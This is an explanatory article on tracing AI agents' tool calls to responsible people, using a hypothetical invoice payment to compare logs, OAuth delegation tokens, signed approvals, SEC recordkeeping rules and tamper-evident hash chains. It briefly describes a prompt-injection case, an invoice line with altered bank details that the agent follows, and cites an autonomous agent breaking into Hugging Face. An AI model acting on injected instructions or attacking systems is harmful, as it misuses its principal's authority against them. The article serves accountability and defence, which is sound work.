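# Audit trails for AI agents: what financial record-keeping and forensic accounting can trace, and where third-party plugins break the trail

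## What it means to trace an agent's action to a person

An audit trail is a record that lets someone who was not present establish who did what, and when. Bookkeepers, banks and computer security staff all keep them, for somewhat different purposes. The *audit trail* entry in ATIS's telecommunications glossary describes a logical path of events that lets a reader trace which transactions changed a record. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for payment cards, also requires the trail to be independently verifiable and complete enough to reconstruct a transaction "from inception to final results".

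An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Agents can pay bills, delete files and email customers, and when one of those actions goes wrong, somebody has to work out who the agent was acting for. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how an organisation can bind an agent's action to a human authorisation so that nobody can credibly deny it later. NIST has since published a summary of the replies on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still taking comments.

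### An invoice for 4,800 euros

In a hypothetical payment that follows an ordinary path, an employee named Ana asks her firm's purchasing agent to pay invoice 7731, for 4,800 euros. The agent calls an invoicing plugin that another company makes and runs. The plugin calls a payment service, which sends the money, but the money reaches the wrong account.

Ana's request goes first to the harness, the code that runs the language model, makes its tool calls and usually writes the log. The harness passes her words to the model with a list of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, which is a tool's name and its arguments, such as "pay invoice" with the invoice number and amount. The harness sends the call to the plugin and passes the result back to the model, which may then produce another call or a message to Ana that the job is done.

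Many agents make this exchange through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. In MCP's terminology, the "host" is the program that holds the conversation and the "server" is the plugin (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). A server may run on the user's own machine or remotely on somebody else's. Ana's plugin is remote, so whatever it does after the call arrives happens on its owner's computers. MCP governs the exchange between the firm and the plugin, but not the plugin's request to the payment service,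 which is between the plugin's owner and the payment company.

Under the same design, the full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only the context it needs. This is sensible for privacy, but it makes problems harder to trace, because the plugin's owner normally receives an invoice number and an amount but not the sentence Ana typed.

Ana's firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use. Surapani and colleagues say the deployer configures the agent, selects the model and tools, sets policy, issues credentials and takes on operational responsibility. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf, and with whose authority, the agent acts. Surapani and colleagues use "principal" more broadly, for any party whose authority, identity or accountability bears on a tool call, including the tools themselves. The narrower sense is better for tracing,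 because the trail has to end at someone who can answer for the payment. Even in that sense, either Ana or her firm could be the principal. Ana gave the instruction, but she spends the firm's money as its employee, so it seems most natural to treat the firm as the principal and Ana as the person who used its authority.

### Three logs, three companies

Three parties along the path can keep logs. The contents vary a good deal in practice, but typical logs for invoice 7731 would look like this.

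| Log | Holder | Usual contents | Usual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Ana's firm | Ana's request, the model's output, the call to the plugin, the plugin's reply | Everything the plugin did between the call and the reply |
| Plugin log | The plugin's owner | The call as it arrived, any supplier lookup, the request to the payment service | Ana's request and the rest of the conversation |
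| Payment log | The payment service | Credential, sum, destination account, time, outcome | The agent, the conversation and quite possibly Ana |

The division resembles one in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an early draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft proposes that the user's side record intent, the agent record its decisions and delegations, and the service record what it carried out. In Ana's firm, one harness records both her intent and the agent's decisions, so those two records are less independent than the draft's diagram suggests.

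The plugin's owner decides whether the plugin keeps a log. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that the client, which calls the tools, log their use for audit. Its security requirements for servers cover input checks, access controls, rate limits and output cleaning, but not logging.

If the firm rents its language model from a vendor over the internet, there may be a fourth log, because the vendor receives every input to the model and returns every output. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that vendors keep these inputs and outputs for a limited time, with a timestamp, a session identifier and the customer's account. These records would link the action to the firm, though not necessarily to Ana, and the vendor cannot see what the plugin or the payment service did.

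Chocron and colleagues also describe a real case of evidence split in this way. In 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff detected the attack and began to reconstruct it. OpenAI had meanwhile noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations. Both companies had good records, but neither set was enough on its own, and no one knew whose agent it was until the two investigations were connected.

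### Debugging logs and audit trails

Many software logs are debugging logs. Developers keep them to find faults, and may sample them, overwrite them after a week or drop the bulky fields. Their usual reader is a colleague who trusts the writer, whereas someone reading an audit trail may suspect the writer of having caused a loss. People easily confuse the two kinds of record, as NIST's *audit log* entry shows. One of its definitions, a chronological record of system activities, fits almost any debugging log. Another, a record that provides documentary evidence of specific events, is much harder to meet.

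*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of logs that look adequate but omit details an auditor needs. In one, an agent queries a database, and the log records the query but not its arguments or the data returned. In another, an agent emails a customer, and the log records the email but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version or that a human approved the second. An auditor cannot tell from such a log whether the agent followed the rules or got around one.

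They also prove, in a result they admit is not deep, that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent kept the rule. Suppose Ana's firm requires a second signature on payments above 1,000 euros. If the harness log has no approval field, nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed the rule for invoice 7731, however long the log is.

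Even a complete log has a weakness if only the party under suspicion wrote it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's record of itself can be useful telemetry for the people who run it, but hold that it cannot bind anyone in the eyes of a third party. Self-recording is also normal. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the harness, the software that runs the agent, was the only writer of the log in all sixteen agent frameworks they examined.

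Attempts to turn logs into evidence often use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data changes the hash. A digital signature is a value computed from the data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key produced the signature and that the data has not changed since. Both methods can reveal later changes to a log entry, but an entry that was false when written will still pass both checks.

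*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning, including the plans the agent rejected. Deployers should configure the logging for their setting and protect it from tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration layer should keep the trails coherent across organisations. For invoice 7731, the nearest equivalent to that operator is Ana's firm, which can write to its own log but can require the plugin's owner to keep one only by contract.

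### Credential, software, authority, cause

Asking who made a payment involves four questions when an agent made it: which credential the caller used, which software made the call, who authorised the payment, and whose instruction caused it. When a clerk logs in and pays a bill by hand, one name is often enough to answer all four. For Ana's payment, each question can lead to a different party.

The easiest thing to trace is the credential, which is whatever a caller presents to gain access, such as a password or an access token. An access token is a string of data that a service accepts as permission to do certain things, usually for a limited time. MCP relies mainly on OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing and delivering such tokens. The payment service can log which credential it accepted, but the plugin may well use one credential of its own for all its customers, in which case the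 credential can be traced only to the plugin's owner. Even a credential in Ana's name would not necessarily show that she authorised the payment. European payment law already applies this caution to human customers. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider's record that someone used the customer's card or login does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised it.

The software that appears to have made a request depends on whose log one reads. The payment service received its request from the plugin, so its log may not mention the agent. The plugin received its request from the firm's harness. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a calling program should now identify itself on every request, and the sample request in the July announcement includes a program name and version number. That would help the plugin's owner recognise the purchasing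 agent. However, the sample doesn't name a person, and the calling program supplies its own description.

Authority is harder to establish, and it is the focus of Surapani and colleagues' review. An agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular action, so the trail has to show whether the right principal authorised this payment within the scope of this task. The harness log records Ana's request, but it doesn't show whether the firm allows her to commit 4,800 euros unless someone has linked the log to the firm's approval rules. Ana authorised payment of an invoice, but quite possibly nobody authorised payment to that account. The European Banking Authority expects a bank to keep records of the authorisation of each payment it executes, including evidence of the request when it came through a payment initiation provider, a regulated firm that starts payments on a customer's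 behalf. Even if the invoicing plugin counts as one, that evidence would cover the plugin's request to the bank, not Ana's request to the agent.

Ordinary logs are worst at showing what caused an action. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call, but not the first agent's part or the choice of add-on. They report the same limit for Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls before they run and signs its records. Aegis captured the immediate executor and the session, but not the full chain above them. A log can therefore have strong protection against tampering and still not show who initiated an action.

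The answer also depends on how the question is worded. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tests for the source of an action, which it defines as the earliest visible step that committed the agent to the aspect of the action in question. If the question is why the agent paid anything, the source is Ana's request, but if it is why the money went to that account, the source may be a line in the invoice or a reply from the plugin. The benchmark guarantees that exactly one visible step is the right answer. An investigator of invoice 7731 can't assume this, because the step that fixed the account number may be in the plugin owner's log, which the firm cannot read.

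*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, also covers which agent planned the action, which one executed it and which constraints applied. These distinctions matter when several agents share a job. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) offers a sample log entry that ties one tool call to a session, a user, a plan and a token. With such an entry, Ana's firm could identify the credential and the software on its own side of the plugin, and establish much of the authority. The user field would contain Ana's name, but that is only a good lead on cause, because an account number can enter the agent's plan from a document she never opened. A court would have further questions, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) separates the legal person for whom the agent acts from that person's authority, capacity and liability for the loss. A log can supply facts relevant to liability but can't decide it.

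The morning after the payment, an investigator has a log entry with the plugin's credential, the sum of 4,800 euros, an account number and the word "executed". The entry would be identical whether Ana picked the wrong invoice, the firm left an outdated supplier list where the agent would read it, the plugin matched the invoice to the wrong supplier, or an outsider altered the bank details before the invoice reached Ana. Finance and forensic accounting have long tied transactions to people by keeping records that nobody can quietly change, comparing separately kept books and documenting the custody of evidence. The question is how far those methods can connect this payment to Ana, the firm, the plugin's owner or an outsider when three companies hold the logs.

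## Naming the person behind each tool call

When an investment firm in the EU trades shares, bonds or derivatives, it sends its national regulator a report of the transaction in a format set by rules called RTS 22. Field 57 identifies the person or computer algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the one responsible for executing it. Regulators use the reports partly to look for market abuse, and these fields help them tell whether two suspicious trades came from the same trader or program.

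### Two names on a trade report

An algorithm has no passport or national identity number, so the firm has to invent an identifier for it. The UK kept RTS 22 after leaving the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) includes it in its handbook. The article on field 57, the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, sets three conditions. The identifier must be unique to each set of code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, whatever markets the algorithm trades in. The firm must use it consistently for that algorithm or version. It must also be unique over time, so a firm can't give a retired algorithm's identifier to a new one.

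If several people made the decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, and it must choose that person by criteria it set beforehand. This seems wise, because after a loss everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. The firm fills in field 57 only when it traded for itself or for a client who had given it discretion, because if the client picked the trade, nobody within the firm made the investment decision.

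Fields 57 and 59 have so far stayed in place during a long revision of the reporting rules. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) consulted on changes to RTS 22, but its *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025) proposed none, so the existing text stays in force. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026) listed optional fields that national regulators should stop treating as a priority, such as the option type and the short-selling indicator, but neither 57 nor 59 is among them. ESMA also wants a single "report once" system to replace three overlapping ones. The law firm Linklaters expects this no earlier than the second half of 2031 (*ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*). ESMA has not yet chosen the new system's fields, so 57 and 59 could still change. The UK is revising its own fields separately, under the FCA's *Improving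 the UK transaction reporting regime*.

### Using another firm's algorithm

ESMA (2020) addressed a case very like Ana's plugin, in which firm A trades through an execution algorithm provided by firm B and wants to know what to put in field 59. ESMA says each firm reports its own side. Firm A enters its own person or algorithm primarily responsible for using B's algorithm, and must not enter B's code. Firm B files a separate report with the code of its own algorithm. The two reports can be matched because A's lists B as the seller and B's lists A as the buyer.

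ESMA adds that firm A's report stays the same even if firm B is not a regulated investment firm and has no duty to report. In that case, no report contains the code of the algorithm that executed the trade.

The answer also covers an order that firm A sends to the market through firm B's algorithm, using firm A's own exchange membership. Firm A must file two reports, one for its trade as B's client and one for the trade on the market. In the market report, field 59 contains "NORE", a placeholder used in place of a name or code.

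Suppose Ana's firm and the plugin's owner had to report payments in the same way. Their records for invoice 7731 would look like this.

| Record | Who decided (field 57) | Who carried it out (field 59) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's firm | Ana | Code of the purchasing agent |
| Plugin's owner | Nobody, because its customer decided | Code of the plugin |

The agent's code goes in the firm's execution field because the agent chose to call the plugin. If Ana had only asked the agent to keep suppliers paid, and the agent had picked invoice 7731 itself, its code would go in the decision field too, and the record would contain no person. RTS 22 allows that for trades, but a firm that wants its trail to end at a person would also need a register of which employee is responsible for each agent.

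Like the unregulated firm B, the plugin's owner would have no obligation under this scheme to write the second row. A payment the plugin made through the firm's own bank login would resemble the order that returns to firm A. The bank's log would contain only the firm's name, as if an employee had made the payment, so the firm would need a separate record of its call to the plugin to show the plugin's involvement.

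Assigning a code to an agent is harder than assigning one to a trading algorithm. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its harness, its standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools, and outside companies control some of these. A vendor may update a model without changing its name, and a plugin's owner may reword a tool description. Under the first condition in RTS 22, any such change would arguably require a new code. The firm could hash the agent's configuration each time it starts and use the hash as a version number, but the hash would omit anything the firm cannot see, such as the weights of a model it rents.

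### Ana and the agent in one token

Trade reports name the responsible parties after the event, but an access token can carry their names with the request, so the service receiving it can log them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out the standard way to do this. Such a token contains statements called claims, usually with the issuer's digital signature. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the party on whose behalf the request is made, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies the party currently using that authority.

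For invoice 7731, the exchange could go as follows.

1. Ana signs in. Her firm's authorization server, which issues its tokens, gives the harness a token with Ana as the subject. The agent has a token of its own.
2. Before calling the plugin, the harness sends both tokens to the authorization server, Ana's as the "subject token" and the agent's as the "actor token". It also states which service it wants to call and what permission it needs.
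3. The server checks the tokens and the firm's policy. Ana's token may include a "may_act" claim, which identifies a party that is allowed to act for her. If the server agrees, it issues a new token with Ana in "sub" and the agent in "act", for use at the plugin only. These tokens can be very short-lived, and the sample in the standard lasts one minute.
4. The plugin now has to call the payment service, where this token isn't valid. It exchanges the token for another one, with itself as the actor. The server puts the plugin in the outer "act" claim and the agent inside it.

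The payment service would receive a token with these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.anas-firm.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "exp": 1796119260,
  "scope": "pay-invoices",
  "sub": "ana@anas-firm.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://invoicing-plugin.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://anas-firm.example/purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is Ana's firm, the audience ("aud") is the payment service, and "exp" is the token's expiry time. The plugin is making the request, the purchasing agent acted before it, and both are acting for Ana. This fits the earlier distinction between the principal and the person, because the firm vouches for the token and Ana is the employee who used the firm's authority. If the payment service logs the claims, its log will contain Ana's name, which an ordinary payment log might well not.

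The last step is the difficult one in practice, because the plugin and the payment service belong to other companies. The company running the payment service has no reason to accept a token from Ana's firm unless the two companies have arranged it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, works through a similar case in which an agent books a business trip for a user named Alice. Each time the request crosses into another company, that company's server issues a new token that keeps Alice as the subject. The proposal standardises how tokens describe Alice and the agent, but the companies must still agree on whether a particular agent may act for her.

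Names further down the chain are also weaker evidence than the outer ones. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, a service must decide on access from the top-level claims and the current actor alone, and earlier actors are "informational only". McGuinness points out that the presence of earlier actors in a token does not mean that its issuer independently authenticated them. The payment service could therefore have fairly strong evidence that the plugin made the request, but it would have the agent's name only secondhand. The chain can also contain more names than programs, since one program that exchanges its token twice may appear twice.

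Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) are trying to make the whole chain checkable, and propose six formats for it in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They note that the existing standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain across successive exchanges. Some of their formats disclose only part of the chain, or only the current actor. A company may have good reasons not to tell its suppliers which internal systems it uses, but an investigator at the far end of the chain would then have less evidence.

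Logs often also contain a "client ID", which identifies a registration with the authorization server but is easy to mistake for the agent's identity. McGuinness warns that one registration may serve many agents, so the client ID doesn't necessarily show which of them was running. If Ana's firm runs thirty purchasing agents under one registration, the log needs the actor's identifier too.

### Delegated token, service account or Ana's own login

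Many agents don't have delegated tokens. Some use a service account, a login that belongs to a program and that many users may share. Others use the login of the person they work for. The choice largely determines what an outside service can log.

| What the agent presents | What the service can log | What its log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own login | Ana | That an agent was involved |
| A service account | The agent, or a group of agents that share the account | Ana |
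| A delegated token | Ana, the current actor and any earlier actors in the token | Why the agent made the call |

An agent that uses Ana's own login leaves the worst record. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, reports that people commonly give agents their personal or company credentials, and warns that this leaves gaps in accountability. It gives the same warning about agents that run on a user's computer under the user's account. The log then records Ana's name whether she or the agent issued the command. She could be blamed for a payment she never saw, or could blame the agent for one she made herself, and the credential wouldn't show which of them made it.

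Token exchange can produce the same result. If the harness sends Ana's token but no token for the agent, the new token may identify only Ana, as its subject. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and within the rights the token grants, the receiving service can't tell the agent from Ana. A firm that has adopted the standard should therefore check that its tokens contain an "act" claim.

A service account makes the record more accurate, since it shows that software made the request. But the outside service's log no longer names Ana, so only the harness log links the request to her. If forty employees use the agent, the payment service records all their payments under one customer. This may be tolerable where the harness log is reliable and each request carries a reference number, but the payment service can't confirm the link to the employee.

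A delegated token does better on both counts, but it doesn't prove which program used it. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If someone steals the agent's token, the thief's requests will appear in the log as the agent's. NIST recommends short-lived tokens and methods such as Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the caller must also show that it holds a secret key. A token protected this way is much better evidence of which software made the call, provided nobody has copied the key too.

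### Approving one payment and no other

The token in the example carries the permission "pay-invoices", which would cover an invoice for 4,800 or 48,000 euros and a payment to any account. Surapani and colleagues argue that the right time to decide on authority is at each tool call, when the operation, target and arguments are known, because a broad permission from the start of a session gives little information about any one action.

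One way to name the person behind a tool call is to tie their approval to the call's exact arguments. The harness stops before the call and shows Ana the supplier, the account number and the sum. When she agrees, her device signs a hash of those details together with the time and a single-use number. The harness, or preferably the payment service, recomputes the hash from the request it is about to carry out and refuses if the two differ, as they would if anyone had changed a digit of the account number after Ana approved it.

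European payment rules already require something similar when people pay online. The code a customer uses to approve a payment generally has to be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. For agents, NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that can describe a permission in much more detail than a phrase like "pay-invoices". It also mentions Transaction Tokens, which would carry authorisation details from one service to the next.

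In Ana's case, the agent sends the plugin an invoice number and an amount, and the plugin may look up the account number afterwards. If Ana approved the agent's call, she approved "invoice 7731, 4,800 euros" but not the destination account. For her approval to cover the account, the plugin would have to prepare the payment, return the account number for her to approve, and only then send the money. Even then, she may not know the supplier's correct account number and could approve a wrong one.

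People who click "allow" fifty times a day stop reading the requests, so their approvals are no longer good evidence that they agreed to anything. NIST compares frequent approval requests to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until a tired user accepts one. A firm would probably do better to require approval for new payees and large sums, and let the agent pay known suppliers within a limit.

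Payment companies have built signed approvals of this kind for shopping. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, records what the user agreed to in digitally signed "mandates". When the user reviews a purchase, the merchant signs the exact basket and price, and the user then signs the same details in a "cart mandate". For purchases the agent makes by itself, the user signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with limits such as a maximum price. Anyone holding a cart mandate can check that the user approved that basket at that price. An intent mandate proves less, because the agent still has to judge which purchase fits the user's description.

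The card networks introduced counterparts in the same year. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues card tokens for a particular agent, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets agents sign their requests so merchants can recognise the agents. Visa's signatures are mainly evidence of which software made the request, whereas AP2's cart mandate is evidence of what the user authorised.

Identity standards for consumers' agents are less settled. FIDO, an industry body for login standards, is working on agent credentials bound to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as still in its early phases. NIST considers consumer agents a harder problem than company agents, because a business has little control over the agent a customer brings and may not be able to distinguish the agent from the customer.

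The seller also signs AP2's cart mandate, and a similar signature would have helped Ana. If her supplier had signed its bank details, an outsider could not have altered them without invalidating the signature. But the firm would have needed to know the supplier's genuine public key, and emailed invoices usually have no such signature.

### Why a valid token leaves the cause open

Suppose that Ana's firm has done all of this except require approval of exact arguments. The agent has a delegated token with proof of possession, and the firm's policy allows Ana to pay invoices of this size. An invoice arrives with a line in which an outsider claims that the supplier has changed its bank. The agent reads it and sends the new account number with the payment request. The token has the same subject, actors and scope as it would for a genuine invoice.

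The token is still good evidence that the firm's server authorized the agent to pay invoices for Ana at that time. But the server issued the token, and the payment service checked it, without any information about what the agent had read. Neither recorded anything about the line in the invoice, so nobody can tell from the token what caused the payment.

Surapani and colleagues explain this by separating two paths that ordinary access control tends to merge. Authority passes from the user to the firm, the agent and any further agents. Information passes from instructions, documents, stored memory and tool results into the model's plan. An email inbox is on both paths, since the agent needs permission to read it and its messages may contain instructions from strangers. When an agent follows such an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection, it uses the user's authority to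 carry out a request from someone who has none.

They treat this as a case of the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which a program with legitimate powers uses them for someone who lacks them. A bank clerk who pays out on a forged letter is in a similar position. The clerk's authority is genuine, so an investigator who checks only that will find nothing wrong.

An honest mistake by the agent would leave the same token. To tell a mistake from fraud, an investigator needs to know where the account number came from. OAuth doesn't record this, so the firm has to keep a separate record of it.

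### What NIST and the financial regulators have asked for

NIST's February 2026 concept paper treats the two kinds of record separately. Booth and colleagues want to link agents to specific users, so that someone remains accountable for what automated systems do, and to link each action to the identity of the agent that took it. Under a separate heading, they propose tracking where prompts and input data came from, so that an organisation can use this information when deciding what an agent may do. Of these measures, only the last would have helped with the altered invoice.

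Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. Booth and colleagues plan to produce a practical guide with worked examples. They limit the first round to agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control and can see more, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. Ana's agent falls within this scope, but an agent run by a plugin might not.

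The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, added a section on generative AI to its yearly account of the risks it sees, the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA defines AI agents as systems that can autonomously perform and complete tasks on behalf of a user. In its own announcement, FINRA warns that multi-step reasoning tasks can make an agent's outcomes difficult to trace or explain, which complicates auditing.

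FINRA also warns that an agent may go beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". A user's actual authority and intent can differ, as they did for invoice 7731. Ana may have had authority to pay 4,800 euros to any account, but she intended to pay one supplier. A token can record the limits of her authority, but evidence of her intent has to come from her request or from an approval that shows the payee.

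Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA's next annual report, for 2027, again asks brokerage firms for tighter controls on AI. In Britain, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain bound by their regulatory obligations when they use agents. Firms therefore have good reason to record which manager is responsible for each agent, whatever the law eventually decides about who made a payment.

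### The fields a tool-call record needs

Trade reports, tokens and approvals suggest a fairly short list of fields. In this table's examples, Ana's firm uses delegated tokens and requires a second signature above 1,000 euros.

| Field | Example for invoice 7731 | Attribution question |
|---|---|---|
| Credential type, issuer and identifier | Delegated token 88213, from the firm's server | Which credential was used |
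| Client ID and current actor | Purchasing registration, agent 14 | Which software made the call |
| Agent code and version | PA-7, with a hash of its configuration | Which software made the call |
| Plugin, its owner and version | Invoicing plugin 3.2 | Which software made the call (here, the onward call to the payment service) |
| Principal, person and responsible manager | The firm, Ana, the head of purchasing | Who authorised it |
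| Scope and the rule that applied | "Pay-invoices", second signature required | Who authorised it |
| Approver, time and hash of the approved arguments | Ana's approval, but no second signature | Who authorised it |
| Original request and the call before this one | Ana's message, then the reading of the invoice | Whose instruction caused it |
| Source of each important argument | Amount from the invoice, account number unknown | Whose instruction caused it |
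| Tool, exact arguments, time and result | Pay invoice 7731, 4,800 euros, "executed" | All four, by fixing which action the record describes |

The record should contain an identifier for the token, not the token itself. NIST notes that keys and tokens are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who can read the file can use them. A log containing working tokens would make it easier to impersonate the agents it is supposed to identify.

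The harness can fill in most of these fields automatically, since it holds the token, runs the agent and sends the call. The blank for the account number is harder to fill. If the agent supplied the number, the harness can search everything the model had read for the same digits and record where they first appeared. This search takes little compute and should work fairly well for account numbers, email addresses and file names. It doesn't work for a choice such as paying today instead of next week, which may have no single source in the text. It also fails if the plugin looked up the account, because the firm's harness never handled the number before the money went out.

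## Keeping a log that cannot be changed unnoticed

A harness log with all of those fields is still a file on the firm's own computers. An employee who approved the wrong payment or an intruder who altered the invoice might want to edit it afterwards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has regulated this risk in brokerage firms' electronic records since the 1990s, through paragraph (f) of its Rule 17a-4.

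### Two ways to keep a broker's records

The SEC was guided by the optical disks of the day, such as CD-ROMs, when it adopted the paragraph in 1997 (SEC, 2022). It required firms to use a "write once, read many" (WORM) format, in which nobody can overwrite or erase a record. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative to WORM, with compliance from May 2023. Firms may now use a system that lets people change a record, as long as it keeps a time-stamped trail from which the firm can recreate the original. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, explains that the alternative lets many brokers keep their records in the systems they already use for business.

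The government's online edition of the rule, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, lists what the trail must contain:

- every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it
- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted it
- the identity of the individual who did so, if applicable
- anything else needed to keep the record authentic and to recreate the original.

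Suppose someone at a brokerage firm wanted to change a payment record from 4,800 euros to 480. Under the trail option, the system would keep both amounts, the time of the change and the person's name. Under WORM, the person could only add a second record, leaving the first unchanged. A firm that chooses WORM must also have an audit system that makes people accountable for what they enter.

Both kinds of system must automatically verify "the completeness and accuracy of the processes for storing and retaining records". This check can show that the system still holds every record it received, but it also passes if a harness never sends an entry for a payment.

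Brokers must keep their main ledgers and trading records for at least six years. They must keep bank statements, bills, business communications and evidence that someone has discretionary authority over an account for at least three. All these records must be easily accessible for the first two years. A broker that let an agent trade a customer's account would presumably have to keep evidence of the agent's authority for at least three years. These periods may change, since the SEC's latest agenda includes possible revisions to brokers' recordkeeping, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*.

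The rule doesn't prescribe hashes or any other cryptographic method. It works largely because the SEC can demand records at any time and punish a firm that tampers with them. A supplier in a dispute with Ana's firm has no such power, and would have to trust that the firm's own administrator had left the storage settings alone. Cryptographic methods let an outsider check the log without trusting the administrator.

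### A hash chain for invoice 7731

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long. Most of these designs use SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash, usually written as 64 characters.

| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana asks for payment of invoice 7731 | none | 3f9a |
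| 2 | Harness calls the plugin: invoice 7731, 4,800 euros | 3f9a | b207 |
| 3 | Plugin replies "executed" | b207 | 61ce |

Suppose someone now changes the amount in entry 2 to 480 euros. A checker recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets e58d, but entry 3 still contains b207, so the two no longer match. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 3f9a.

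But computing a hash requires no secret, so the person who changed the amount can also replace b207 with e58d in entry 3, whose hash then becomes 09d4. The log is consistent again, and even in a long log a computer could quickly repair all the later entries. Removing entries from the end is even easier. If entry 3 is deleted, entries 1 and 2 still match, and the log appears to stop before the plugin replied.

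The remedy is to keep the latest hash somewhere the editor can't reach. If the firm's outside auditor receives "61ce" on the evening of the payment, the auditor can later recompute the chain and see that it no longer ends in that value. The hash reveals nothing about the payments to the auditor. It also can't restore the original amount, so the firm needs a backup of the log as well. The SEC's trail option requires a firm to be able to recreate the original record, and a hash chain alone doesn't make that possible.

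### Proving one entry out of a million

Checking one payment against the auditor's hash in a simple chain requires every entry from that payment to the end. This is slow for a large log, and it would show Ana's supplier the firm's dealings with everyone else. A Merkle tree solves both problems. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach worked out in 2009 how to use one for tamper-evident logs.

If the log has eight entries, the firm hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two together to get a single value called the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the firm supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 1, the combined hash of entries 3 and 4, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The reader hashes entry 2, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final value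 matches the root.

Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof that it contains a given entry. A million is about 2 to the power of 20, so the proof for a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Crosby and Wallach's design also lets a firm prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. An auditor who has kept yesterday's root can detect edits, deletions or entries cut from the end without downloading the log. As with a chain, the auditor must have obtained that root before the tampering.

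### Keys, time stamps and public logs

Signing each entry doesn't fully protect the log from a later intruder. If the signing key is on the same computer, someone who breaks in can rewrite last month's entries and sign them again.

In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a remedy that changes the key after every entry. The computer starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted outsider. It uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first entry, hashes the key to make the next one, and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in at entry 500 finds only the current key. The intruder can't feasibly reverse the hash to recover the keys for entries 1 to 499, and so can't forge those entries. The outsider can regenerate every key from the first one and check the whole log.

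The intruder could still delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter log that looks valid. Requiring every log to end with a closing entry makes the deletion detectable, because the intruder no longer has the key needed to add one at the earlier position. The outsider who holds the first key could forge any entry, since that key is enough to compute all the others. The firm therefore shouldn't give it to anyone with an interest in the payments.

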